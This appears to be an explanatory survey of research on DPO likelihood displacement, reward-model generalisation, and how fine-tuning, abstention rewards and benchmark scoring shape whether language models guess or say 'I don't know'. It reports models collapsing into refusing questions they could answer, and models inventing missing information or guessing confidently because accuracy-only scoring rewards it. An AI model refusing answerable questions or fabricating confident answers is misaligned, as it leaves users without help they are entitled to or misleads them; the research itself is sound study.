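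Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, found that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected answers fell steadily under DPO. They trained a small model 100 times over on 1% of a dataset to make the changes easy to see, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

These measurements also need careful interpretation because any particular long answer is already very unlikely. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 50%, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 10^60. Making it 150,000 times less likely frees almost no probability for anything else. Users would notice a difference only if the many similar answers became less likely too. Cho and colleagues think this probably happens, but they infer it from how language models work.

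In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) measured how direct preference optimization (DPO) changed the log-probabilities of individual tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the token that fell furthest in each answer typically dropped by about 10, making it some 22,000 times less likely. A single word can therefore account for most of an answer's fall in probability, while the same answer with a different word in that place remains likely. Im and colleagues think this is why DPO can improve a model's writing even as it makes the chosen answers less likely.

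Their own remedy adds a penalty when the total probability of the two compared answers changes. In the earlier example, the total rose from 20% to 25% in the first outcome and fell to 1.25% in the second. In its basic form, the penalty is the squared natural logarithm of the ratio of the new total to the old. That is 0.05 for the first outcome and 7.7 for the second, so the penalty steers training toward the first. In practice, the researchers adjust the probabilities for answer length. On the Llama model, the penalty raised scores by more than 20% on a test of writing quality and by more than 9% on general benchmarks, both in relative terms.

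### How DPO judges new answers

A model trained with DPO also works as a reward model, because its implicit reward ranks any two answers to a query, including those nobody compared. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared this ranking with that of an ordinary, explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons. They used three chatbots with about 2 to 7 billion parameters and checked how often each method picked the answer the dataset marked as better.

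On new pairs from the training dataset, the two methods performed about equally, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of the experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most.

Datasets can differ in both their prompts and their answers, so the researchers also changed one at a time. They changed the prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. They changed the answers by keeping the same kind of prompts but having a different language model write the answers, which GPT-4 then judged. The explicit model was more accurate in both tests.

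This difference carried over into training. Lin and colleagues gave a DPO-trained model two more rounds of training, using either the implicit or the explicit reward to label new answers. The model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

Later results were more mixed. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward on general chat data using six language models. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit one when the researchers paraphrased or translated the test answers, but it did as well or better on mathematics and programming. So a new subject does not always hurt the implicit reward, even though it had done worse on news articles.

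Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. An explicit reward model scores an answer from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which can be similar for two answers that mean the same thing. The implicit reward adds up changes in the probabilities of specific tokens. Training can therefore raise the implicit reward of one answer while leaving the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lowering it.

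They also tested a rival explanation, that the implicit reward must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. The task was to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. The model's implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more often than an explicit reward model (98.0%). The same model could not produce any correct routes, so learning to recognize good answers did not depend on learning to write them.

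### Disputed causes of displacement

Several explanations for likelihood displacement start from the pairs of answers being compared. Jian and colleagues show that the effect of one training step on the chosen answer depends on how much that answer has in common with the rejected one. When the two are nearly alike, making one less likely tends to make the other less likely too. Let g_c and g_r be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make the chosen and rejected answers more likely. The chosen answer becomes less likely when |g_c|² is smaller than g_c · g_r, the overlap between the two directions. For example, if |g_c| is 1, |g_r| is 3 and the angle between them is 60 degrees, the overlap is 1.5 and both answers lose probability.

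*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* supports this view by citing Razin and colleagues' finding that removing pairs of answers with similar internal representations can reduce displacement more effectively than adding ordinary training on good answers.

Cho and colleagues instead attribute the drift toward uncompared answers to the shape of DPO's loss. Halving the rejected answer's probability reduces the loss exactly as much as doubling the chosen answer's. But if the chosen answer starts at 40%, its probability can grow at most 2.5-fold, while the rejected answer's can keep halving indefinitely. Other researchers had attributed the drift to DPO's fixed dataset, since the model never writes new answers for anyone to judge during training. Cho and colleagues accept that this may contribute but argue that the loss would allow the drift anyway. When they limited how much lowering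 the rejected answer's probability could reduce the loss, a small model scored 27.2 for following instructions, compared with 25.3 under ordinary DPO.

The starting model may matter too, since Jian and colleagues found DPO sensitive to it. One proposed remedy is to first train the model to imitate the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected ones are not very unlikely when DPO starts. This did not help in Mouiche and Bahi's comparison, where chosen answers fell by 12.20 with the extra training and 11.90 without it.

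Im and colleagues argue that no existing explanation fits every method of this kind. Some methods do not use a starting model in their loss, so explanations that depend on one cannot apply to them. The researchers propose that the common cause is the missing constraint on total probability, which their penalty partly restores.

Remedies based on different explanations have all reduced displacement in their inventors' tests, so a remedy's success does not show which explanation is right. The explanations are also partly compatible. The loss permits the probabilities of both answers to fall, similarity between the answers makes this more likely, and softmax helps determine which other answers gain probability. The softmax effect is not limited to DPO or language models. Mouiche and Bahi found the same kind of redistribution in multiclass logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, when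 they repeatedly lowered the probability of a class that was already unlikely.

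## Questions beyond what a language model knows

A language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, when it learns to predict a large body of text. In fine-tuning, a developer trains it on a much smaller set of examples of how to respond. Some of these examples are about people, places or events that the pretraining text hardly mentioned. They might include a correct biography of an obscure politician the model learned nothing about in pretraining.

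Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that finetuning examples about things a model doesn't know largely determine how it responds when a user later asks about something else it doesn't know. The finetuning examples are judged inputs, but the user's question is not.

### The best blind guess

For a familiar question, the model can reduce its loss by drawing on what it learned in pretraining. For an unfamiliar question it usually can't find the answer, but it can still learn which response does best on unfamiliar examples as a group. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as follows:

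P_unf = the distribution P that minimizes Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. L is the loss, and sᵢ is the feedback for example i, which can be a target answer or a rule for giving rewards. The formula does not contain the question, so the guess is the same for every question. The hypothesis is that the model learns this guess during fine-tuning and falls back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar. Image classifiers also drift toward a constant guess on strange pictures, but theirs reflects all of their training data, not just the unfamiliar examples.

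The researchers measured how unfamiliar a question was by testing the model before fine-tuning it. They showed it a few sample questions with answers, then the question itself. For MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, they counted a question as unfamiliar if the model gave the right letter a probability below about 70%. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they sampled 12 answers and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. The same question can therefore be familiar to one model and unfamiliar to another.

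### Changing the labels on unfamiliar questions

Most of the experiments used Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The researchers changed only the training feedback on unfamiliar examples.

In one version of the multiple-choice data, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the answers to the familiar examples were still spread evenly, but half of the unfamiliar examples had the answer B and half had C. The loss for each example is −log of the probability the model gives the right letter. On the unfamiliar examples in the second version, the best blind guess is 50% each for B and C, which gives a loss of 0.69 per example, compared with 1.39 for 25% on each letter.

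Both models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved toward 25% for each letter, while the second moved toward 50% each for B and C, even when the right answer was A or D.

For trivia, the researchers compared three ways of labeling the examples:

| Labels in the fine-tuning data | Responses to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
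| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the correct answer for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | The same mixture as for familiar questions |

The third labeling, a control, contained as many "I don't know" labels as the second, but the model did not learn to reserve that response for questions it couldn't answer. To teach a model when to abstain, the labels have to match what that model doesn't know.

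The first labeling is the most worrying because every label in it is true. A developer who carefully corrects all the answers in a dataset may still train the model to give definite answers to questions beyond its knowledge.

### What a guess is worth

Kang and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning. They gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. In one version, abstaining also cost 3 points. A random guess among four options is then worth

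0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

A blind guess earned −1.75 on average. In one version abstaining earned −3, so guessing was the better blind response. In the other, abstaining earned 0, so abstaining was better. As questions became less familiar, models trained with the first reward guessed more, and those trained with the second abstained more. The same happened on trivia questions.

As in Wang and colleagues' penalty test, answering still pays when the chance of being right is high enough. With the second reward, that chance must be above 60%. Their rule always gave 0 for abstaining. More generally, if a right answer earns a, a wrong one loses b, abstaining earns c and the chance of being right is p, answering pays when

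p > (b + c) / (a + b)

When abstaining is penalized as much as a wrong answer, c is −b and the threshold is 0%. With rewards of 1, −1 and 0, the threshold is 50%, and *TIAR* (2026) points out that it does not change with the difficulty of the training questions.

### Reward models that guess high or low

Reward models also default to a blind guess on unfamiliar inputs. In a simple test, researchers trained a model to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Half of the familiar training examples were correct. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the model's predictions for unfamiliar test answers drifted toward 1, whether or not those answers were right. The predictions drifted toward 0 when all the unfamiliar training examples were incorrect.

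A reward model can overestimate or underestimate a response, and the two errors have different effects on a model trained with it. Suppose a biography earns 2 points for each true fact and loses 3 for each false one. If the reward model scores an invented fact as true, the invention earns 2 points, and training encourages more like it. If it scores a true fact as false, the trained model learns to leave that fact out. Kang and colleagues expected overestimates to do more harm because they lead to false biographies rather than short ones.

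They therefore built a *conservative* reward model, which tends to give low scores to what it can't check. They had Llama 2 7B write the training examples, labeled the facts in them as true or false, and trained a reward model, also built from Llama 2 7B, on these examples. Most of what Llama writes about unfamiliar topics is false. The reward model has the same gaps in its knowledge, so most of the training examples unfamiliar to it have low scores. For comparison, a standard reward model learned from text written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which included true facts that Llama could not recognize. The standard model greatly overestimated rewards on unfamiliar inputs, while the conservative one did not.

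The researchers then used each reward model to train Llama to write biographies and to summarize the plots of books and films. These are the average shares of facts that were true:

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning only | With standard reward model | With conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

Models trained with the two reward models stated about the same number of true facts, so the gain came from stating fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the model with only supervised fine-tuning described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is wrong only about the short films.

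Caution may not explain the whole gain. The conservative reward model learned from Llama's own writing, which is also what it had to score, so it faced a smaller distribution shift than the standard one. An automatic fact-checker, FActScore, provided both the training labels and the final scores, so a policy could have benefited from FActScore's mistakes.

### How far the finding reaches

With the same model and questions, changing the feedback on unfamiliar examples shifted the default response from a wrong answer to "I don't know", so a model's confidence on unfamiliar questions is not inevitable.

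But the test questions came from the same collections as the fine-tuning examples, so they were unfamiliar in content but not in style. The experiments do not show whether a model that learned to abstain on trivia would also abstain in a long conversation about law. Kang and colleagues add that their account describes entirely unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar. They also fine-tuned each model for a single task. For the version published in 2025, they repeated the trivia tests with Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, and found the same pattern.

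### Later tests of abstention rewards

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining more finely. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on four-option medical questions with an added "I don't know" option. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The thresholds below come from the formula above:

| Reward for abstaining | Certainty needed to answer | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
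|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The models abstained more often as the reward for abstaining rose, as expected from the arithmetic. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen was right on 82% of the questions it answered, compared with 67.5% before training, so it was abstaining mostly on questions it would have gotten wrong. Granite stopped answering altogether, although it had been right on 47% of the questions before training. The test set had only about 100 questions, but that difference is too large to be due to chance.

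The two models' average scores suggest an explanation. If Granite answered every question, it would earn about 0.47 − 0.53 = −0.06 points per question, which is less than the abstention reward in the last two rows. Qwen would earn 0.675 − 0.325 = 0.35, slightly more than the highest abstention reward. During training, a model may learn whether answering earns more than abstaining on average before it learns which questions are worth answering.

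Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar dividing line in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026). Their model was right on 70% of the grade-school math problems it answered. It earned a fixed reward for "I don't know", a larger one for a right answer, and nothing for a wrong one. In this test and six others, one response earned a sure reward and the other earned one only if it passed a check. When the uncertain response was worth more on average at the start of training, no run ended with the model almost always taking the sure reward.

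### How a penalty can silence a model

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how abstention can spread to questions the model can answer. Many questions share the same parameters, so when answering loses points on most of them, training lowers the model's tendency to answer all of them. The size of each correction is proportional to

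P(answer) × P(abstain)

This product is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers 0.1% of the time, so the push to resume answering an easy question is 250 times weaker at the lower rate. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model shrinks by the same factor, so it doesn't get the model answering again either.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mix of easy and hard questions on which answering everything would lose points. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer them, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones. In a single run, a model with 7 billion parameters also stopped answering,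 but it started again after more than 6,000 steps.

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), can also change the penalty for wrong answers without the developer noticing. It samples several responses to each question and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one is wrong. The wrong answer scores −2.65 whether the penalty was 1 or 4.5, because the division cancels out the size of the penalty. A penalty of 4.5 should make the model answer only when it is at least 82% certain, but once answers become this rare, the effective threshold is 50%.

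Collapse is not inevitable. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B a reward of 1 for either a right answer or an expression of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. Abstaining always earns the full reward under this rule, so the model has no incentive to answer. Yet it abstained selectively, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The results may differ because Che and colleagues made their models choose between answering and refusing with the first token. They have not tested refusals in free wording.

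A model can also abstain too rarely for rewards to teach it to abstain. Before training, Granite said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of open-ended math problems, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and the trained model never abstained. Kang and colleagues had avoided this problem by first training their models to abstain about half the time. When Jha and colleagues taught Granite to abstain on a random 30% of medical questions before reinforcement learning, it learned to abstain on math. Its wrong answers fell from 34% with reinforcement learning alone to 26%, but its right answers fell from 66% to 35%.

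Che and colleagues recommend taking abstention out of training. During training, the model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the reward includes a Brier-score term, as in Damani and colleagues' method. The developer applies a confidence threshold only when people use the model. In their tests with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of easy questions answered from 47% to about 80%. But they read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the result does not show that a chatbot could state it equally well in words.

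### Errors on facts the model already had

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar examples can also damage answers to familiar questions. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learn new facts slowly in fine-tuning and, once they have learned them, make more errors about facts they already knew. The models may have learned to guess blindly on unfamiliar questions and then started doing the same on familiar ones.

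Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested whether fine-tuning on new facts makes models hallucinate because it trains them to answer without knowledge. They taught a model which countries various invented places were in. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the model were simply learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds should reduce its accuracy on real places by similar amounts. After a million new facts, that accuracy had dropped by 39 percentage points with realistic names but by at most 4 with codes. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names.

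This is good evidence that most of the damage to known facts has another cause. It is weaker evidence against the blind-guess hypothesis, which concerns questions the model could not answer in the first place. A model might also learn to guess only when it is given a code, which would not affect questions about real cities.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on questions about invented people, such as what each person had studied. When all the examples of one kind of fact were new to the model, its attention to the person's name fell. This would fit blind guessing, since a model that makes little use of the name will give similar answers about everyone. Adding a small number of known facts late in training restored much of the attention and reduced errors.

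The name in a question can also affect whether a commercial chatbot answers it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model say it lacks information. It is on by default, and patterns of activity associated with well-known people or things switch it off. Claude therefore answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated the patterns for a known answer, Claude said that Batkin plays chess.

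Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Still, the finding shows that a chatbot can abstain by default, and it suggests how that default fails on partly familiar questions. For example, if Claude recognizes a person's name but has learned nothing else about them, the name can be enough to switch off the default, and Claude invents a plausible answer.

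## Unanswerable questions put to models trained on answerable ones

A teacher writes the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit on a blackboard and erases one of them. The average of the remaining numbers is 35 7/17. Which number did the teacher erase? The answer is 7, because only the numbers 1 to 69 fit. But if the problem doesn't say that the numbers start at 1, it has no single answer. The teacher could also have written the numbers from 27 to 44 and erased 37.

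*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) uses a problem like this, with the starting number removed, to illustrate a side effect of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model trained this way assumed without basis that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Knowing more would not have helped the model here, although it could have helped with the trivia questions in the previous section.

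Unanswerable problems are usually missing from RLVR training because the checking program needs a reference answer, so abstaining never earns a reward. A model that always gives a number therefore earns as much reward as one that gives a number only when the problem determines it. The two would differ only on unanswerable problems, which are unjudged inputs in this training.

A developer can easily give a model feedback on unanswerable questions by deleting a condition needed to solve a problem and rewarding the model for noticing. This is easier than finding out whether people a bank refused would have repaid their loans.

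### Removing information from competition problems

Shi and colleagues started with DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to make problems unanswerable by deleting a necessary condition, making one vague, adding an unrealistic one, asking about something not in the problem, or removing the question. In one problem, o3-mini changed "the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" to a set of "some positive integers". It could leave a problem alone if no plausible change would work.

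Two of the researchers checked 300 of the altered training problems and judged 87% of them to be properly unanswerable, so roughly one in eight of the altered training problems was faulty. The two agreed only moderately with each other, because establishing that a competition problem has no answer can take considerable work. For testing, the researchers used 246 altered problems that people had verified.

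Shi and colleagues then used RLVR to train four small language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They report that standard training could still cut refusals by more than 80%. In the example they describe, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards, a fall of 73%. Most of the models rarely refused even before training, and training made their refusals much rarer.

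In a second version of the training, altered problems replaced 10% of the data. "I don't know" earned 1 on these, and a right answer earned 1 on the others. Everything else earned 0. These are the shares of unanswerable questions that each model refused after training:

| Model | Word problems: standard | Word problems: 10% altered | Factual questions: standard | Factual questions: 10% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
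| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

People wrote the word problems, so three of the models had learned something that also applied beyond o3-mini's style of alteration. The factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, came from a collection called SelfAware and were unlike anything in the training data.

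All the factual questions in the test were unanswerable, and all the answerable questions were mathematical. Shi and colleagues take the factual results as a sign that the models learned to reason about what they don't know, but a simpler possibility is that the models learned to refuse anything other than a solvable math problem. Such a model would score just as high on the questions about aliens, but would also refuse to name the capital of France. A test that mixed answerable and unanswerable factual questions could distinguish between the two explanations.

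Accuracy on solvable math fell modestly, by at most 5 percentage points on grade-school problems and by 3 to 10 points on a set of 40 harder competition problems. When altered problems made up half the training data, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 55% to 45%. That training set also contained only half as many solvable problems, so some of the loss may come from training on fewer of them.

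The smallest model hardly changed when 10% of the problems were altered, but its refusal rate reached about 90% when 30% were. It may have refused too rarely at first for training to reward many refusals, which was also the problem with Granite on open-ended math.

This reward still doesn't encourage a model to answer "I don't know" when a solvable problem is too hard for it, because that answer scores 0, the same as a wrong one. The method trains a model to notice missing information, and any effect on how it handles solvable problems that are too hard for it would have to come from extrapolation.

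### AbstentionBench

People often ask chatbots questions without including the information needed to answer them. A user might ask how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) brings together 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in total. Some questions lack necessary details or have an unclear intent, and others rest on a false premise, such as asking whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. The rest ask about matters that are unknown, subjective or too recent for the model to have learned about.

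The researchers counted a response as abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem with the question. Their main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. They tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, which are far less capable than today's.

To measure the effect of training for reasoning, they compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chatbots from which developers had built them:

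| | Abstained when it should | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 46% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71% | 75% |
| s1.1 32B | 43% | 80% |

The reasoning models were more accurate but abstained less, by 20 and 28 percentage points, which average to the 24% drop that Kirichenko and colleagues report. Abstention also fell in math and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasizes. The models often made up the missing information, and sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite final answer.

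This comparison does not isolate the effect of RLVR. DeepSeek R1 Distill is a distilled model, trained on the output of a larger model, DeepSeek R1. Its fall in abstention could come from imitating R1's confident style.

The Tülu 3 models provide a more direct test, because their developers released a copy after each stage of training. The stages are supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and RLVR on math and on instructions whose fulfillment a program can check. The table gives averages over all the datasets:

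| After this stage | 8B: abstained | 8B: accuracy | 70B: abstained | 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| DPO | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| RLVR | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

RLVR reduced abstention by only 1 or 2 points. It also barely raised accuracy, so there may have been too little training to show what more extensive RLVR would do. Preference training raised abstention by 10 points in both model sizes.

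Contrary to the averages, supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced abstention in the smaller Tülu model on questions with missing context, such as the one about the dog. This happened before RLVR began. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained few such questions. So a lack of feedback on unanswerable questions can do damage at any stage of training. The Tülu data also included training examples from one of the benchmark's sources, which may have inflated the gains on other kinds of questions.

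Because people can express uncertainty in many ways, the researchers used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to classify whether each response was an abstention. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 88% of sampled responses, and two larger models did about equally well. It correctly labeled 83% of abstentions and, based on its other scores, mislabeled about 9% of definite answers as abstentions.

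Errors of this kind would usually make a real difference look smaller. Suppose one model abstains on 70% of questions and another on 40%. The judge would count about 61% abstentions for the first and 39% for the second, shrinking the 30-point gap to 22. This assumes the judge errs at the same rates on both models, but the annotated sample came only from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. The judge might handle the longer answers of reasoning models differently, which is unlikely to explain a 24-point drop but could easily explain one of 1 or 2 points.

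As s1.1's reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed level on one set of math problems and fell on another. Changing the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 had no consistent effect on abstention. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of the questions at 8 billion parameters and 68% at 405 billion.

A simple instruction worked better. When the researchers told the models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification if a question was unclear, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, with little increase in needless abstention. Some of the failures therefore came from how the models interpreted the request. But Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that an instruction can make up for poor reasoning about uncertainty.

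### What accuracy-only scoring rewards

Developers also use scores on public tests to choose between models and training methods, and most of these tests score answers by the same rule as RLVR. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gives credit for "I don't know", and only a little.

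They prove that guessing is the best policy under such scoring. Abstaining earns 0. The test accepts at least one answer, so at least one possible answer must have some chance of being accepted, and giving that answer has an expected score above 0.

If a question has no acceptable answer, a guess and an abstention both score 0, so a model loses nothing by guessing. A model that is 95% sure a problem is unanswerable should still guess, because there is a 5% chance that the problem has an answer and a guess could earn a point.

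Kalai and colleagues give an example with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last column subtracts a point for each wrong answer:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | 20.6 − 76.8 = −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | 16.0 − 20.8 = −4.8 |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Deducting more than about 0.08 points for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking. If each wrong answer lost a full point, both models would score below 0, the score of a model that never answers.

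The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is used. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose an *open rubric*, in which each test question states the scoring for errors and abstentions. A model could then guess only when guessing is harmless, much as students adapt to different marking rules in exams.

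When the researchers told both models that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question. It got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the table came from abstaining rather than from knowing less.

These figures also show that GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have gotten wrong. Under the new instruction, it answered additional questions amounting to about 62% of the whole test. The share of the test it answered correctly rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so it was right on roughly 9% of the additional questions.

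The researchers then tested a simple way to reduce errors in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. With ordinary questions, this lowered accuracy in all four models (from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised every model's score. A different procedure, which chose the better of the two answers and never abstained, also scored higher under the open rubric with no penalty.

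The models generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below 0 at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. Wang and colleagues found a more severe version of this problem, in which models hardly reacted to the penalty.

The experiment shows which methods a scoring rule would favor, but it involved no training under a new rule. Whether open rubrics would reduce guessing in practice depends on developers adopting them and on models applying what they learn to ordinary conversation, where, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. In RLVR, the scoring rule affects model behavior more directly because it is itself the training signal.

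### How often leading models guess in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, already penalizes wrong answers in one of its benchmarks. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models cannot search the web and are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

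The company calls its measure of guessing the "hallucination rate":

guess rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

The measure is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not get fully right. Every question has an answer, so the test concerns facts that a model does not know and gives little evidence of whether it notices that a question is unanswerable.

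The figures below use a revised set of questions. The company published those for Gemini, Claude and GPT-6 Astra in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) in October, and those for GPT-6.2 in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) in November:

| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | max | 59% |
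| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | max | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | max | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | not given with this figure | 4% |

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before answering. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes tests of Argon at "high", its highest setting, so the difference in labels does not necessarily mean that Google's models ran below their maximum effort. But these figures don't show how much of the gap would remain if all the models reasoned for the same length of time.

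Rates can change quickly within one company. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had lowered OpenAI's rate from 92% to 51% on the earlier questions. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often on the revised questions than GPT-6 Astra had.

A low guess rate is also different from a high level of knowledge. Carbon got 58% of the questions right and Argon 48%. The company's main score for this test subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. If the revised version still uses the original formulas, which reproduce both Gemini scores to within a point, Claude got about 65% right. The best of the three models then depends on the penalty for a wrong answer:

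| | Right | Wrong | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | 17.3% | **65.3** | 48.0 | −21.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.0% | 4.6% | 58.0 | **53.4** | 35.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48.0% | 2.1% | 48.0 | 45.9 | **37.5** |

The models in this range, from 4% to 59%, are all reasoning models, and RLVR is standard for such models. If Google also uses it, then RLVR does not have to produce a model that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues also prove that pretraining alone creates pressure toward false answers about facts that appear only once in the data. The Gemini results show that later training, or something else in how Google builds its models, can largely overcome that pressure on this kind of question.

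The figures do not show what Google did differently. It might have rewarded abstention, trained on questions its models could not answer, or added a calibration term. The incentive to make such changes has grown because Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 5% of its overall ranking on avoiding wrong answers in this test, though accuracy on the test still counts for 10%.

Part of the spread may also come from how each model interprets the instruction to answer only if confident. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's guess rate by the same formula was 25% with no instruction about scoring and 98% when researchers told it that abstaining would earn nothing, although its knowledge and training were the same in both cases. A model that guesses on 59% of the questions it misses may therefore have a lower threshold for "confident" without being any worse at telling what it knows.

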